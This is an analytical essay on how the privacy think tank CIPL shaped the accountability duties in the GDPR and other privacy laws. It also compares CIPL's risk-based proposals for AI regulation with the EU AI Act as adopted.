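# The influence of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership on accountability in the GDPR and on risk-based AI law

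## What CIPL is and what it meant by accountability

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a think tank on privacy and data policy. Its member companies fund it, and the law firm Hunton subsidises it. Since 2009 CIPL has promoted accountability, the duty of an organisation to take measures that make data protection rules effective and to be able to demonstrate this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has imposed that duty since 2018 on every controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Privacy laws elsewhere contain similar duties, and CIPL now argues for the same approach to regulating artificial intelligence (AI). It is unclear how much CIPL contributed to the adoption of these duties, because the idea is older than CIPL and regulators were promoting it too.

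### Founding, funding and methods

A group of companies and the law firm Hunton, then called Hunton & Williams, founded CIPL in 2001, according to CIPL's *Who We Are*. CIPL has offices in Washington, Brussels and London. Its presidents work at Hunton, which also has a large practice advising companies on privacy law.

CIPL describes its work as "funded by our members and subsidized by Hunton Andrews Kurth LLP", the firm's name after a merger. It now has more than 80 members and project supporters. The members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and TikTok, along with banks, drug makers and consumer brands such as Nike and Unilever. According to CIPL's *Tailored Membership for Meaningful Impact*, companies at the "Advisory" level, one of several membership levels, help to set its policy agenda and co-write its papers. Campaign groups have criticised this arrangement.

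Much of CIPL's output is public. CIPL's *A Year in Review* (2025) lists 42 publications, 22 responses to government consultations, 20 events and more than 40 panels and keynotes. Anyone can compare a consultation response with the law that followed it, but CIPL's private meetings are harder to trace. Advisory members get "closed-door discussions with global regulators", and an older version of CIPL's *Who We Are* also mentions one-on-one meetings. In 2025 CIPL began a series of full-day roundtables under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. CIPL's membership page offers companies "a direct pathway to influence global data policy", but this is marketing, and shows only what CIPL thinks companies want to buy.

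Martin Abrams led CIPL while it developed its position on accountability. He retired on 1 September 2013. Bojana Bellamy, previously global director of data privacy at the consulting firm Accenture, succeeded him the next day, according to Hunton & Williams' *Bojana Bellamy to Assume Presidency of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership*. Abrams then ran the Information Accountability Foundation, a non-profit organisation that continued the Accountability Project, a series of expert meetings he had started in 2009 with CIPL as secretariat. The project's funders had wanted to incorporate it separately, according to The Privacy Advisor's *Abrams To Lead Information Accountability Foundation*. The early work is therefore part of both organisations' history, and CIPL should not get all the credit for it.

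### Accountability before 2009

CIPL did not claim to have invented accountability. Its first paper on the subject, *Data Protection Accountability* (2009), surveys earlier texts. It is called the "Galway paper" below because it came out of the Galway Project, the first phase of the Accountability Project.

The earliest of these texts is the *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, adopted it on 23 September 1980. Accountability is one of the Recommendation's eight basic principles. In the OECD's summary, a data controller should be accountable for complying with measures that give effect to the other principles. The principle makes the controller responsible but doesn't specify what the controller must do or be able to show.

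The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, did not use the word "accountability". Article 6(1) set out principles such as fair processing and limited purposes, and Article 6(2) required the controller to ensure compliance with them. Article 6 did not require the controller to demonstrate compliance.

Canada went further in its private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) of 2000, which makes accountability its first principle. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada says it comes first because organisations are to use it to "give life to" the other principles. The law obliges organisations to adopt procedures to protect personal information, set up a way of handling complaints, train staff and explain their policies. They also stay responsible for data that they pass to an outside processor. These duties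 are already several parts of what privacy professionals now call a privacy management programme, which is the set of policies, staff, training, risk assessments and checks that an organisation uses to put data protection into practice.

Two further precursors concern cross-border data transfers. The Privacy Framework of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which its member economies endorsed in 2005, repeats the OECD principle and applies it to both domestic and international transfers. Binding corporate rules are written by a corporate group, and bind the whole group, so that it can move personal data from the EU to its own companies elsewhere. EU data protection authorities (the public regulators that enforce data protection law) examine whether the group has the procedures to follow its rules. Companies therefore already had to show a regulator that they had such procedures,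 though only for these transfers.

### The Galway paper

The gap that CIPL claimed to fill was a practical one. Many texts called for accountability, but nobody had clearly set out how a company demonstrates it, how a regulator measures it or why individuals should trust it. A small group of experts met in January 2009, and a larger one from government, industry and academia met in April. CIPL published the paper in October, with five "essential elements":

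1. Commitment by the organisation, and internal policies consistent with external criteria. The criteria come from law, accepted principles or industry best practice, and the organisation's top management approves the policies.
2. Mechanisms to put the policies into effect, including tools, training and education. Training is compulsory for the key people who handle personal data.
3. Internal oversight, assurance reviews and external verification. An independent body checks the programme from time to time. An internal audit department may do this if its auditors report to an independent entity.
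4. Transparency and mechanisms for individual participation. People learn what the organisation does with their data and can see and correct them, with some exceptions.
5. Remediation and external enforcement. The organisation offers a way to complain and obtain redress, and a public authority has the last word.

CIPL presented accountability as an exchange. Organisations would gain discretion over how to reach privacy goals, and could devote fewer resources to formalities such as notifying authorities of their processing. In return, they would have to show on request that their systems worked, even if no breach had occurred.

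The larger change was to rely less on consent. Much US privacy law relied on a model in which the company publishes a privacy policy and the customer reads it and decides. CIPL argued that this model no longer suited data analytics and long chains of vendors, and that the main burden should move from the individual to the organisation. Organisations would still seek consent where it was workable, but would have to make "responsible, disciplined decisions" without it where it was impossible or "highly impractical".

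The Galway paper records consumer advocates' worry that people would lose some control over their own data. CIPL replied that individuals would keep their rights and be relieved only of the work of policing the market. That reply depends on someone checking the organisation's decisions. CIPL gave final responsibility to regulators, yet it also wrote that direct regulatory oversight could no longer guarantee privacy. It hoped that private "accountability agents", such as the operators of privacy seals, would make up for regulators' limited resources, but it put off the question of who would vouch for the agents.

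CIPL's work on accountability was mainly meant to address cross-border data transfers. Under the 1995 Directive, transfers out of the EU depended largely on whether the destination country had adequate law. CIPL wanted a company's obligations to follow the data wherever the company processed it, and authorities to rely on one another's supervision. It saw binding corporate rules as the nearest existing model. Whether accountability should also govern data protection within a country had come up in discussion by 2009, but it was a secondary question. CIPL thought that reinterpreting existing law, and amending it where necessary, could achieve much of what it wanted, and it did not call for a new general duty in EU law.

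### From the Paris paper to the CIPL Accountability Framework

The project's scope widened in 2010 with its second phase, the Paris Project, which held meetings in March and June with the help of the French data protection authority. CIPL published the results in October as *Demonstrating and Measuring Accountability* (2010), the Paris paper, and later reprinted both papers in a compendium, *Accountability*.

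By then the Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities until 2018, had proposed a general accountability duty for all controllers. CIPL wrote that this proposal "prompted" the project to look beyond transfers to the full range of data protection. By CIPL's account, then, the regulators' proposal came first, although several of those regulators had also taken part in the Galway meetings.

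The experts in Paris turned the five elements into nine "fundamentals". CIPL (2019) later reduced the list to seven elements, the CIPL Accountability Framework. The three lists overlap heavily:

| Subject | Galway paper, 2009 | Paris paper, 2010 | CIPL Accountability Framework, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Organisational commitment | Executive oversight; staffing and delegation | Leadership and oversight |
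| Written rules | Internal policies tied to external criteria | Policies | Policies and procedures |
| Training | Tools, training and education | Education and awareness | Training and awareness |
| Risk | No separate element | Ongoing risk assessment and mitigation | Risk assessment |
| Checks | Internal oversight and external verification | Periodic review of the whole programme | Monitoring and verification |
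| Openness | Transparency and individual participation | No separate element | Transparency |
| Failures | Remediation and external enforcement | Complaint and breach handling; internal enforcement; redress | Response and enforcement |

The Galway paper already linked protection to the risk for individuals, but the experts in Paris made the main addition, a separate duty to assess risk. An organisation has to examine each new product or use of data, reduce the risks it finds, and be able to show regulators its criteria, its decisions and their effect. Under the 2019 framework, it also weighs the risks against the benefits of using the data. Risk assessment is the core of the risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the risk, and in CIPL's version the organisation makes the assessment.

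External control became less prominent over the same decade. In 2009, the title of one element included outside verification. Ten years later, CIPL asked for "regular internal or external audits", and the enforcement it listed as an element meant a company acting against its own violations. CIPL still insisted that regulators could enforce accountability, and that accountability was not self-regulation or "a self-serving concept pushed by industry".

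In the Paris paper, organisations choose which of the nine fundamentals suit their business, data and risks. They then certify themselves, and an authority or a recognised agent reviews the filing, hears complaints and makes spot checks. CIPL expected formal certification mainly from companies that wanted something in return, such as permission to transfer data or relief from registration. It left open whether the review should come before a programme starts or only after a problem.

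Agreement became harder to reach as the plans grew more concrete. CIPL's *Implementing Accountability in the Marketplace* (2011), which dealt with accountability as a requirement for every organisation, reported that consensus on all issues had become "more challenging". The project's last two years went into a self-assessment tool for organisations and further work on risk. According to CIPL's *Organizational Accountability*, CIPL later matched the practices of 17 organisations to its framework and collected 46 case studies. The case studies illustrate what accountability programmes look like, but they come from organisations that joined a project to promote accountability, so they cannot show whether the programmes protect people better than other rules would.

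### An example: a retailer that profiles its customers

Suppose a supermarket chain uses its loyalty card to build a profile of each customer and choose discounts. The profiles may reveal a pregnancy, an illness or money problems. Under the Paris fundamentals and the later framework, the chain would first put a senior executive in charge of privacy, who would have trained staff and report to the board. It would write a policy on which data the marketing team may combine.

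Before the launch, it would carry out a privacy impact assessment, reviewing the data, considering what harm each inference could do, weighing that harm against the benefit and deciding what to change. It might leave pharmacy purchases out of the profiles, for instance, or forbid offers aimed at people who seem to be in debt. It would train the marketing staff on these limits and write them into its contract with any outside analytics firm. Customers would get a clear notice about the profiling, a way to see and correct their data, and a contact for complaints. Auditors would periodically check whether staff followed the rules, and managers would discipline those who did not.

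The chain has to keep evidence of all this. If a data protection authority asks, it should be able to produce the approved policy, the assessment with the reasons for each decision, the training records, the complaints log, and the latest audit and the corrections that followed. CIPL wrote that where a law requires accountability, the lack of a demonstrable programme is a violation "even if no other violation occurred".

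The assessment is the weak point, because the chain judges the risk to its customers while earning money from their profiles. CIPL asks companies to reduce risks "as much as possible", but its framework sets no level of risk at which the chain would have to give up the profiling. A regulator can inspect the chain's reasoning and reject it if it has enough staff to do so.

### Four tests of influence

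CIPL's papers came out before the GDPR and resemble parts of it, but both could have drawn on the OECD Guidelines, Canadian law or the regulators' own work. Four questions help to establish whether CIPL influenced the GDPR.

- Was the idea there before? For the bare principle the answer is yes, by 29 years. The test is more useful for the details, such as the duty to demonstrate compliance or a separate duty to assess risk.
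- Did CIPL have access to the drafters? The timing and the people both matter. In Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Centre for Information Policy Leadership President Bojana Bellamy Named to POLITICO's Tech 28*, the firm reported that the news organisation had cited Bellamy's access to the regulators who enforce the GDPR. Access to enforcers is weak evidence about who shaped the text.
- Does the text bear CIPL's mark? Words such as "training" and "policies" prove little, since PIPEDA and many corporate compliance manuals contained them. A distinctive phrase or structure that appeared first in a CIPL paper would count for much more.
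- Would the law probably have been the same without CIPL? Nobody can observe this directly. The best available evidence is whether other people with power over the text were already asking for the same thing, for reasons of their own.

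## Drafts, dates and participants behind the GDPR and other privacy laws

### Two drafting projects in 2009

Two groups were writing about accountability in 2009. The Spanish data protection authority was coordinating a draft of international privacy standards for the world's data protection commissioners, and CIPL was running the Galway Project. The consultancy Galexia listed the two initiatives separately in *Benchmarks for Global Privacy Standards* (2009), but several regulators took part in both.

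The Spanish draft predates both CIPL's Galway paper and the April meeting. The Galway paper cites version 2.3 of the draft, dated 24 February 2009, which already had an accountability principle and allowed data transfers where an organisation demonstrated that it was responsible. The first Galway meeting was held a month before that version, in January, to set the scope of the inquiry and look for existing research and legal precedents. Ideas from that meeting might have reached the Spanish drafters informally, but this is hard to prove or rule out.

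The Galway paper lists 40 participants. Eleven of them worked for European data protection authorities:

- Peter Hustinx, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversaw the EU institutions' own use of data and advised on new laws, and one of his staff;
- Billy Hawkes and Artemi Rallo Lombarte, the heads of the Irish and Spanish authorities, each with a colleague;
- five officials from the French, Italian and UK authorities.

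The OECD, the Canadian privacy commissioner's office, the US Federal Trade Commission and Japan's consumer agency each sent one person. Seventeen participants came from private firms, including Google, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Oracle and Procter & Gamble. Bellamy attended for Accenture, four years before she took over CIPL. Gus Hosein of Privacy International was the only participant from a campaign group.

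CIPL stated that the list showed only participation and did "not imply endorsement" of the paper. The list is therefore good evidence that CIPL had access to the participants, but not that they agreed with the paper. Regulators could also have influenced CIPL, since the Irish authority hosted the meetings and regulators could comment on CIPL's draft.

The commissioners adopted the Spanish-led text in Madrid on 5 November 2009, a few weeks after the Galway paper came out. The Agencia Española de Protección de Datos' *Proposed Resolution on International Standards of Privacy* lists twelve authorities as its main sponsors, seven of which had sent someone to Galway. According to Hunton's *Observations on Standards Document Adopted by 31st International Conference*, businesses and privacy advocates joined two of the drafting meetings, but only data protection authorities attended the final one.

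The commissioners, who met as the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, called the result *International Standards on the Protection of Personal Data and Privacy* (2009). It is a non-binding text known as the Madrid Resolution. Section 11 requires an organisation to take all necessary measures to follow the rules and to have internal mechanisms for demonstrating to individuals and authorities that it does. Section 22 encourages states to promote privacy officers, training, independent audits, impact assessments, binding codes of practice and plans for responding to breaches. Under section 25, authorities and courts should consider such measures when deciding on liability and penalties. By the end of 2009, regulators had their own text containing most of what CIPL meant by an accountability programme.

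### The Article 29 Working Party's draft article

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, began consulting the public on data protection reform in May 2009, according to its *Impact Assessment* (2012). The Article 29 Working Party replied on 1 December with its *Joint contribution to the Consultation of the European Commission* (2009), also known as WP168, and asked the Commission to add an accountability principle to the law.

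The wording of that request closely followed the Madrid Resolution, the commissioners' text from four weeks earlier. Both texts call for having "the necessary internal mechanisms in place" to demonstrate compliance. The Galway paper makes the same point in different words, so the shared phrase points to the resolution as the source.

On 13 July 2010, the Article 29 Working Party turned its request into draft law. Its *Opinion 3/2010 on the principle of accountability* (WP173) proposed a two-sentence article that would require controllers to implement "appropriate and effective measures" to ensure compliance with the Directive's principles and obligations, and to demonstrate compliance to the supervisory authority on request. The duty would cover all controllers, public and private.

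The draft article did not say which measures a controller must take. The opinion gave ten examples:

- internal review before new processing starts;
- written and binding policies;
- an inventory of processing operations;
- a data protection officer and other responsible staff;
- training;
- procedures for access, correction and deletion requests;
- complaints handling;
- breach management;
- impact assessments in specific circumstances;
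- audits or other checks that the measures work in practice.

A privacy officer at a CIPL member company would have recognised nearly all of this. But the Madrid Resolution had already listed privacy officers, training, audits, impact assessments and breach procedures, and the Working Party reprinted that list in full. Complaints handling was already in Canadian law.

The Working Party wrote that the accountability principle was "not new in itself" and cited the OECD Guidelines, the Madrid Resolution, a draft privacy standard from the International Organization for Standardization, the APEC framework, Canada's PIPEDA and binding corporate rules. It also cited compliance programmes in financial regulation and competition law. In a footnote to this list, it described CIPL as "engaged in an initiative to explore the effects of the principle". The footnote links to CIPL's website but does not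 mention the Galway paper or its five elements. It shows that the Working Party knew of the project but doesn't establish that the Working Party relied on it, although public regulators might have had reasons not to credit a group that companies fund.

The regulators and CIPL agreed that measures should vary with risk and that accountability could reduce the paperwork of notifying authorities. They differed on what a company should get for having a good programme. In the Galway paper, CIPL had suggested that policymakers find a way to judge an organisation accountable even if its practices did not exactly match local law. Paragraph 38 of WP173 rules this out: a programme offers no legal presumption of compliance, and a controller with well-run measures may still break the law and face enforcement. The Working Party offered only that authorities "could give weight" to a programme when they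 set sanctions.

The Working Party was also more wary than CIPL of private certifiers. It warned that competition among them could lower standards, and wanted authorities to help certify the certifiers.

### From Article 22 to Articles 5(2) and 24

CIPL sent the Commission proposals in January 2011, after the Working Party had twice asked for an accountability principle. Richard Thomas, a former UK Information Commissioner and by then an adviser to Hunton & Williams, guided the response. According to Hunton & Williams' *Modernise Data Protection Laws says Former UK Information Commissioner* (2011), CIPL's two priorities were an accountability principle and "Binding Global Codes" that would let companies transfer data worldwide without a regulator's prior approval.

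The principle was not yet certain to become law, and more support from any source could have helped. Hunton reported on its blog that, at a conference in Budapest that June, a Hungarian justice official said some members of the Council, where EU governments negotiate laws, had not fully accepted it. According to the same post, Hustinx agreed with Paul De Hert, a law professor, that *I v. Finland*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, was important for accountability in European law. In that case, a Finnish hospital could not establish who had looked at a patient's records. The judgment gave European lawyers a reason, independent of CIPL, to want provable compliance.

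The Commission published its proposal for the GDPR on 25 January 2012. Article 22 set out the general duty and listed specific duties under it, including documentation, security, impact assessments and data protection officers. It also required controllers to verify that their measures worked, using independent auditors where proportionate. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission attributed the article to the debate on a principle of accountability but did not name any of the participants.

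Regulators in the Article 29 Working Party welcomed Article 22 in their *Opinion 01/2012 on the data protection reform proposals* (2012), but asked for duties that took account of a controller's size and the nature of its processing. They also wanted authorities to be able to consider accountability measures when setting fines. They called for more impact assessments, including for some small-scale processing, and proposed requiring one wherever processing was "likely to" present specific risks. The final GDPR also uses "likely to" in its rule on impact assessments.

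CIPL liked the general duty much more than the specific ones. In *Accountability, Risk Assessment and Binding Corporate Codes*, a draft dated March 2013, it called Article 22(1) "simple, sound and flexible" but accused the Commission of misapplying accountability to justify "new and inflexible burdens". CIPL wanted the withdrawal of much of the mandatory text on data protection by design, documentation, security, impact assessments, prior consultation and data protection officers. Every controller would instead have to be ready to show its policies and measures to an authority on reasonable demand. Risky processing would still require an impact assessment, but the company would normally keep it to itself. If the assessment showed a high risk of serious harm, the company would have to adopt a Binding Corporate Code, a certified, public and legally binding privacy programme.

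CIPL joined an argument that governments had already begun. Its draft quotes a Council note from December 2012, according to which many delegations wanted risk to be the main criterion for calibrating duties. CIPL proposed legislative wording for this and complained that nobody else had done so. Regulators were also still working with CIPL. According to Hunton, the Polish authority had agreed to facilitate the Accountability Project in February 2013.

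The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. The GDPR calls this duty "accountability". Article 24 requires the controller to take measures that ensure and demonstrate compliance with the whole regulation, in proportion to the nature of the processing and the likelihood and severity of the risks. The table shows the main duty in each successive text.

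| Text | Duty to act | Duty to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Galway paper, October 2009 | Policies tied to external criteria, and mechanisms to apply them | Be prepared to demonstrate "upon request by the proper authorities" |
| Madrid Resolution, November 2009 | "All the necessary measures" | "Necessary internal mechanisms" for demonstrating observance |
| Working Party, December 2009 | "The necessary measures" | "Necessary internal mechanisms" to demonstrate compliance |
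| Working Party, July 2010 | "Appropriate and effective measures" | Demonstrate compliance to the authority on request |
| Commission proposal, Article 22(1), January 2012 | Policies and "appropriate measures" | "Be able to demonstrate" compliance |
| GDPR, Article 24(1), April 2016 | "Appropriate technical and organisational measures" | "Be able to demonstrate" compliance |

Each official text takes words from an earlier one. Even the final phrase, "technical and organisational measures", comes from the security article of the 1995 Directive. The Galway paper's "upon request" resembles the Working Party's 2010 wording, but the phrase is ordinary legal language.

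### What CIPL got and what it did not get

All five Galway elements have counterparts in the GDPR, but the match is weakest where the elements are most specific. Transparency, individual rights, redress and supervision by a public authority were already in the 1995 Directive. Article 24 requires internal data protection policies only where they are proportionate, and does not require top management to approve them. Training is one of a data protection officer's tasks, but many controllers do not need to appoint an officer. The GDPR has no mandatory equivalent of the Galway paper's external verification. The Commission had proposed independent audits where proportionate, but the legislators replaced them with a duty to review and update measures where necessary, and left certification voluntary.

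CIPL's specific requests had mixed results. It got the accountability principle, the end of general notification to authorities, duties that vary with risk and, in Article 47, explicit recognition of binding corporate rules. Regulators or governments had also supported each of these.

CIPL was less successful where it asked for lighter duties than regulators wanted. In 2011 it argued that the law should encourage impact assessments and privacy by design but not make them mandatory, and it was sceptical of a simple "right to be forgotten". The GDPR requires data protection by design and, for high-risk processing, impact assessments. It also contains a right to erasure, which it calls the "right to be forgotten" as well. Most of the other duties that CIPL wanted to trim in 2013 survived, though some apply in fewer circumstances, and the Binding Corporate Code did not become law.

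CIPL also failed to make accountability the main basis for transfers. The GDPR still starts with whether the destination country has adequate protection, and offers binding corporate rules, which an authority must approve in advance, as one of several alternatives. Thomas had called prior approval "meaningless" in 2011, when hundreds of thousands of companies were moving data every day. CIPL (2026) has since commented on EU recommendations about how companies should apply for that approval, and called binding corporate rules the "gold standard for privacy governance".

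A good programme does not guarantee a reward either. Under Article 83, authorities must consider a controller's technical and organisational measures when they decide on a fine, and an approved certification can help to show compliance, but neither gives the company immunity. The commissioners had agreed on a similar position in Madrid, and the Working Party had repeated it in 2010.

In 2013 CIPL wanted the law to spell out the harms that make processing risky, such as physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation, discrimination and the denial of rights. Recital 75 of the GDPR, part of its explanatory preamble, has a similar list, which may owe something to CIPL's drafting. The similarity is weak evidence at best, because the Commission's 2012 draft already had a shorter list in its passage on data breaches, and any lawyer asked to list privacy harms would include most of these items.

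CIPL therefore got what it wanted mainly where public authorities wanted the same thing. This could mean that it had little influence of its own, or that its influence came early, through the discussions with regulators in 2009 and 2010. The drafts alone cannot establish which is right.

### Laws and guidance outside the EU

*Government Access to Personal Data and Transnational Interoperability* describes the basic norms of accountability as common enough worldwide to help democracies make their privacy rules work together. CIPL promoted accountability in many of the places where these norms are now common, but shared vocabulary alone is not enough to link CIPL to a particular law.

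The best-documented contact was in Canada. On 17 April 2012 the federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia published *Getting Accountability Right with a Privacy Management Program*, which sets out what they expect of organisations' programmes. Elizabeth Denham, by then commissioner of British Columbia, had attended the Galway Project as a federal official. Six months before the guidance, Abrams presented the "essential elements" of accountability at a privacy conference in Vancouver. According to Hunton, he interviewed Denham about the guidance on a CIPL call in May 2012. That month Microsoft, whose privacy staff had also been at Galway, published Denham's *Accountability in Privacy* (2012) on its blog.

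These contacts make some influence on the guidance plausible. But PIPEDA already required several parts of such a programme, and the federal office had published a self-assessment tool for companies before the Galway Project began. CIPL in turn drew on Canadian law, and in 2013 it called the Canadian guidance "widely-praised".

The guidance then became a model for others, as the Hunton Privacy Blog's *Canadian Privacy Authorities Release Accountability Guidance* (2012) had predicted. When the OECD revised its Guidelines in 2013, it added a duty to have a privacy management programme and to be prepared to demonstrate it to an authority. Jennifer Stoddart, the Canadian federal commissioner, chaired the expert group for the revision. CIPL could also have influenced the revision through an OECD official who had been at Galway, but the term "privacy management programme" and Stoddart's role both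 suggest that the duty came from Canada. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a guide to privacy management programmes in 2014, with the same main headings as the Canadian one.

APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules are a system in which approved "accountability agents" certify companies' rules for moving data between member economies. Although APEC leaders endorsed the system in November 2011, two years after the Galway paper, CIPL borrowed from APEC. The APEC Privacy Framework had already encouraged such rules, and CIPL cited them in the Galway paper as one of the nearest existing models of accountability.

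Elsewhere the wording again suggests other sources:

- **Singapore.** The Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 makes an organisation responsible for personal data "under its control" and requires it to designate someone to ensure compliance. PIPEDA has the same phrase and the same requirement.
- **Colombia.** A 2013 decree requires controllers to be able to demonstrate, at the regulator's request, that they have taken "appropriate and effective" measures. This is almost a translation of the Working Party's draft article.
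- **Brazil.** The data protection law of 2018 requires organisations to demonstrate that their measures are effective, and describes a privacy governance programme that they may adopt. It followed the GDPR by two years and shares much of its structure.

CIPL may have helped regulators in these countries interpret or apply the rules, but that influence would not explain how the rules got into the laws.

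### The UK's attempt to replace specific duties

The UK came close to trying the exchange that CIPL had proposed to the EU in 2013. After the UK left the EU, the government's September 2021 consultation, *Data: a new direction*, proposed that every organisation run a privacy management programme suited to its size and its data. In return, the government would abolish the detailed record-keeping rules and the requirements for data protection officers and impact assessments. Most respondents opposed removing the officer and assessment requirements.

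The government went ahead with a softened version. Its bill would have replaced the data protection officer with a "senior responsible individual" from management, and limited record-keeping and assessments to high-risk processing. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. A new government then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which left out both the programme and the relief from specific duties, so UK controllers still have to appoint officers, carry out assessments and keep records on much the same terms as under the GDPR. The Act added a duty to help people complain directly to the organisation and to acknowledge complaints within 30 days.

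## CIPL's proposals compared with AI laws and frameworks

### The 2014 dispute over risk

CIPL's proposals for AI grew out of its work on privacy risk, which it published in 2014, while the EU was negotiating the GDPR. Many governments wanted a controller's duties to vary with risk, but it was unclear how far this should go. Risk could affect only how much a controller must do to comply, so that a hospital keeps more detailed records than a bakery, or it could also determine whether some rights and rules apply at all.

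The Article 29 Working Party issued a short statement on the risk-based approach on 30 May 2014. It accepted that duties such as documentation and impact assessments could vary with the risk. But it said that people's rights of access, correction, erasure and objection had to apply however low the risk, as did principles such as purpose limitation, which bars controllers from reusing data for incompatible purposes. Without naming CIPL or anyone else, the regulators complained that people were wrongly presenting the risk-based approach as an alternative to these rights and principles.

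Three weeks later CIPL published a white paper, *A Risk-based Approach to Privacy*. Under its method, an organisation lists the threats from a new use of data, such as excessive collection or theft, and scores the likelihood and seriousness of any resulting harms, such as financial loss, distress or damage to society. The organisation also weighs the risks against the benefits. CIPL wrote that this would complement existing law, not replace it, so both sides agreed in principle that people keep their rights even when the risk is low.

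They still differed over how far risk should affect the meaning of a rule, and CIPL's later work on AI makes this clearer. CIPL's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2020) states that attention to risk "does not diminish the obligation to comply fully with data protection law". It also proposes that purpose limitation should depend less on the terms on which an organisation collected the data and more on the risk of the new use. It argues that training an algorithm should count as compatible with the original purpose because nobody makes decisions about individuals at that stage. Purpose limitation would still apply to every organisation, but each organisation's own risk assessment would largely determine what the rule forbids.

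The GDPR mostly follows the Working Party in that the duties it imposes vary with risk but people's rights do not. CIPL's reading of purpose limitation has some support in the text, since the possible consequences for individuals are one of several factors in deciding whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose.

### What CIPL wanted for AI

CIPL did not want a separate AI law if existing law was enough. In 2020 it preferred "technology-neutral" rules, which deal with the effect of a decision whether or not AI made it. It warned that AI-specific law could duplicate existing rules and deprive society of some of AI's benefits. CIPL offered companies a chart that plotted the sensitivity of the data against the impact on individuals. The higher a project scored on either, the more controls the company should add. Recommending songs would need less scrutiny than helping a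 car avoid pedestrians.

In a White Paper of February 2020, the European Commission suggested regulating mainly high-risk AI, and treating AI as high-risk if both the sector and the use were risky. CIPL responded to the Commission's consultation that year, and on 22 March 2021 it published recommendations for the planned AI law. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Responds to the EU Commission's Consultation on the Draft AI Act* (2021) lists the main ones: regulate only high-risk AI, define high-risk AI by its use rather than by rigid sectors, let companies assess their own products, and create an AI innovation board.

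In 2023, CIPL's *Ten Recommendations for Global AI Regulation* recommended that legislators set outcomes and leave the methods to companies, consider benefits along with risks, and make demonstrable accountability central. In February 2024, a CIPL paper matched the AI programmes of 20 organisations to the CIPL Accountability Framework. CIPL's *EU Member States*, a list of its EU publications, describes these as "leading organizations", so they are not a representative sample. Both papers came too late to affect the basic structure of the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The second also came after negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023.

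### Two meanings of "risk-based"

CIPL and the EU both call their approaches to AI risk-based, but they disagree about who should judge the risk. In CIPL's approach, a company that builds a tool to rank job applicants estimates how often the tool would reject people unfairly and how much this would hurt them. The company then weighs these harms against benefits such as faster or more consistent hiring, and chooses its controls accordingly.

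In the AI Act, legislators have already classified recruitment as a high-risk use by listing it in Annex III, so the company must meet a full set of requirements before it sells the tool. The final Act has an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. However, the exception does not cover systems that profile people, as a tool that ranks applicants by their predicted performance normally would.

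The Act has other fixed categories. Article 5 bans some practices, such as social scoring, and a company cannot avoid the ban by showing that a practice's benefits outweigh its risks. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency duties, and most other AI systems are subject to few duties or none.

To bring the two approaches closer together, CIPL (2021) asked in its response to the draft Act that the requirements for high-risk AI be "properly calibrated" to the organisation's own risk assessment. The draft already required providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, to take their risk management into account when complying. The final Act kept this rule but does not let providers drop a requirement because their own assessment shows a low risk.

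The German government's Data Ethics Commission is a better-documented source for the categories than CIPL. In 2019 it proposed five levels of regulation, from no special rules for harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. The European Commission cited that proposal in its White Paper.

### How the AI Act treated CIPL's requests

CIPL welcomed the draft Act because it "incorporates several recommendations" from the March 2021 paper. But that paper appeared only 30 days before the draft, and the Commission had suggested concentrating on high-risk AI more than a year earlier. Self-assessment was also already common in EU product safety law. CIPL is most likely to have influenced the Commission's decision, after the White Paper consultation, to stop requiring that the sector as a whole be risky for AI to count as high-risk. But the Commission received 1,215 contributions, so CIPL was one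 of many possible influences.

CIPL's detailed requests of July 2021 allow a closer comparison because legislators could still change the text then. The definitions in the right-hand column also appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the current law.

| Subject | CIPL's request, July 2021 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
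|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Only systems that learn, adapt and make decisions | Systems that infer outputs from inputs; they "may" adapt |
| Ban on manipulation | Narrower and clearer terms | Requires significant harm, but also covers deceptive techniques |
| Allocating tasks at work | Do not treat ordinary task allocation as high-risk | High-risk if based on behaviour or personal traits |
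| Biometric authentication | Keep outside the Act | Defined separately and left off the high-risk list |
| Errors in training data | Drop the error-free standard or ask for best efforts | Free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| Serious incidents | Leave out events that only "might" lead to harm | Events that lead to harm, directly or indirectly |
| General-purpose AI | Main responsibility on the organisation using it | Separate duties for the model's provider |
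| Sensitive data for bias testing | Allow for all AI systems | Allowed for high-risk systems |

CIPL got much of what it asked for on definitions and technical standards, and the change on training data is especially close to its request. But any company that trained models had reason to object to a requirement that the data be error-free, which CIPL itself said would have made a common training method impossible. On biometrics, CIPL pointed out that the Commission's White Paper had already distinguished identification from authentication.

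CIPL was less successful where it wanted the law to cover less. It had asked for narrow bans, but the number of banned practices rose from four in the draft to eight in the final Act. On general-purpose AI, CIPL had argued that customers should bear most of the responsibility because a model's provider cannot know how they will use it. The Council and the European Parliament instead added a chapter of duties for model providers (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025).

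### Risk management, quality management and training

All seven elements of the CIPL Accountability Framework have rough counterparts in the EU AI Act, including written policies, risk assessment, monitoring and corrective action. The closest matches are Article 9 on risk management and Article 17 on quality management, and the wording of both suggests that they were drawn from product safety law.

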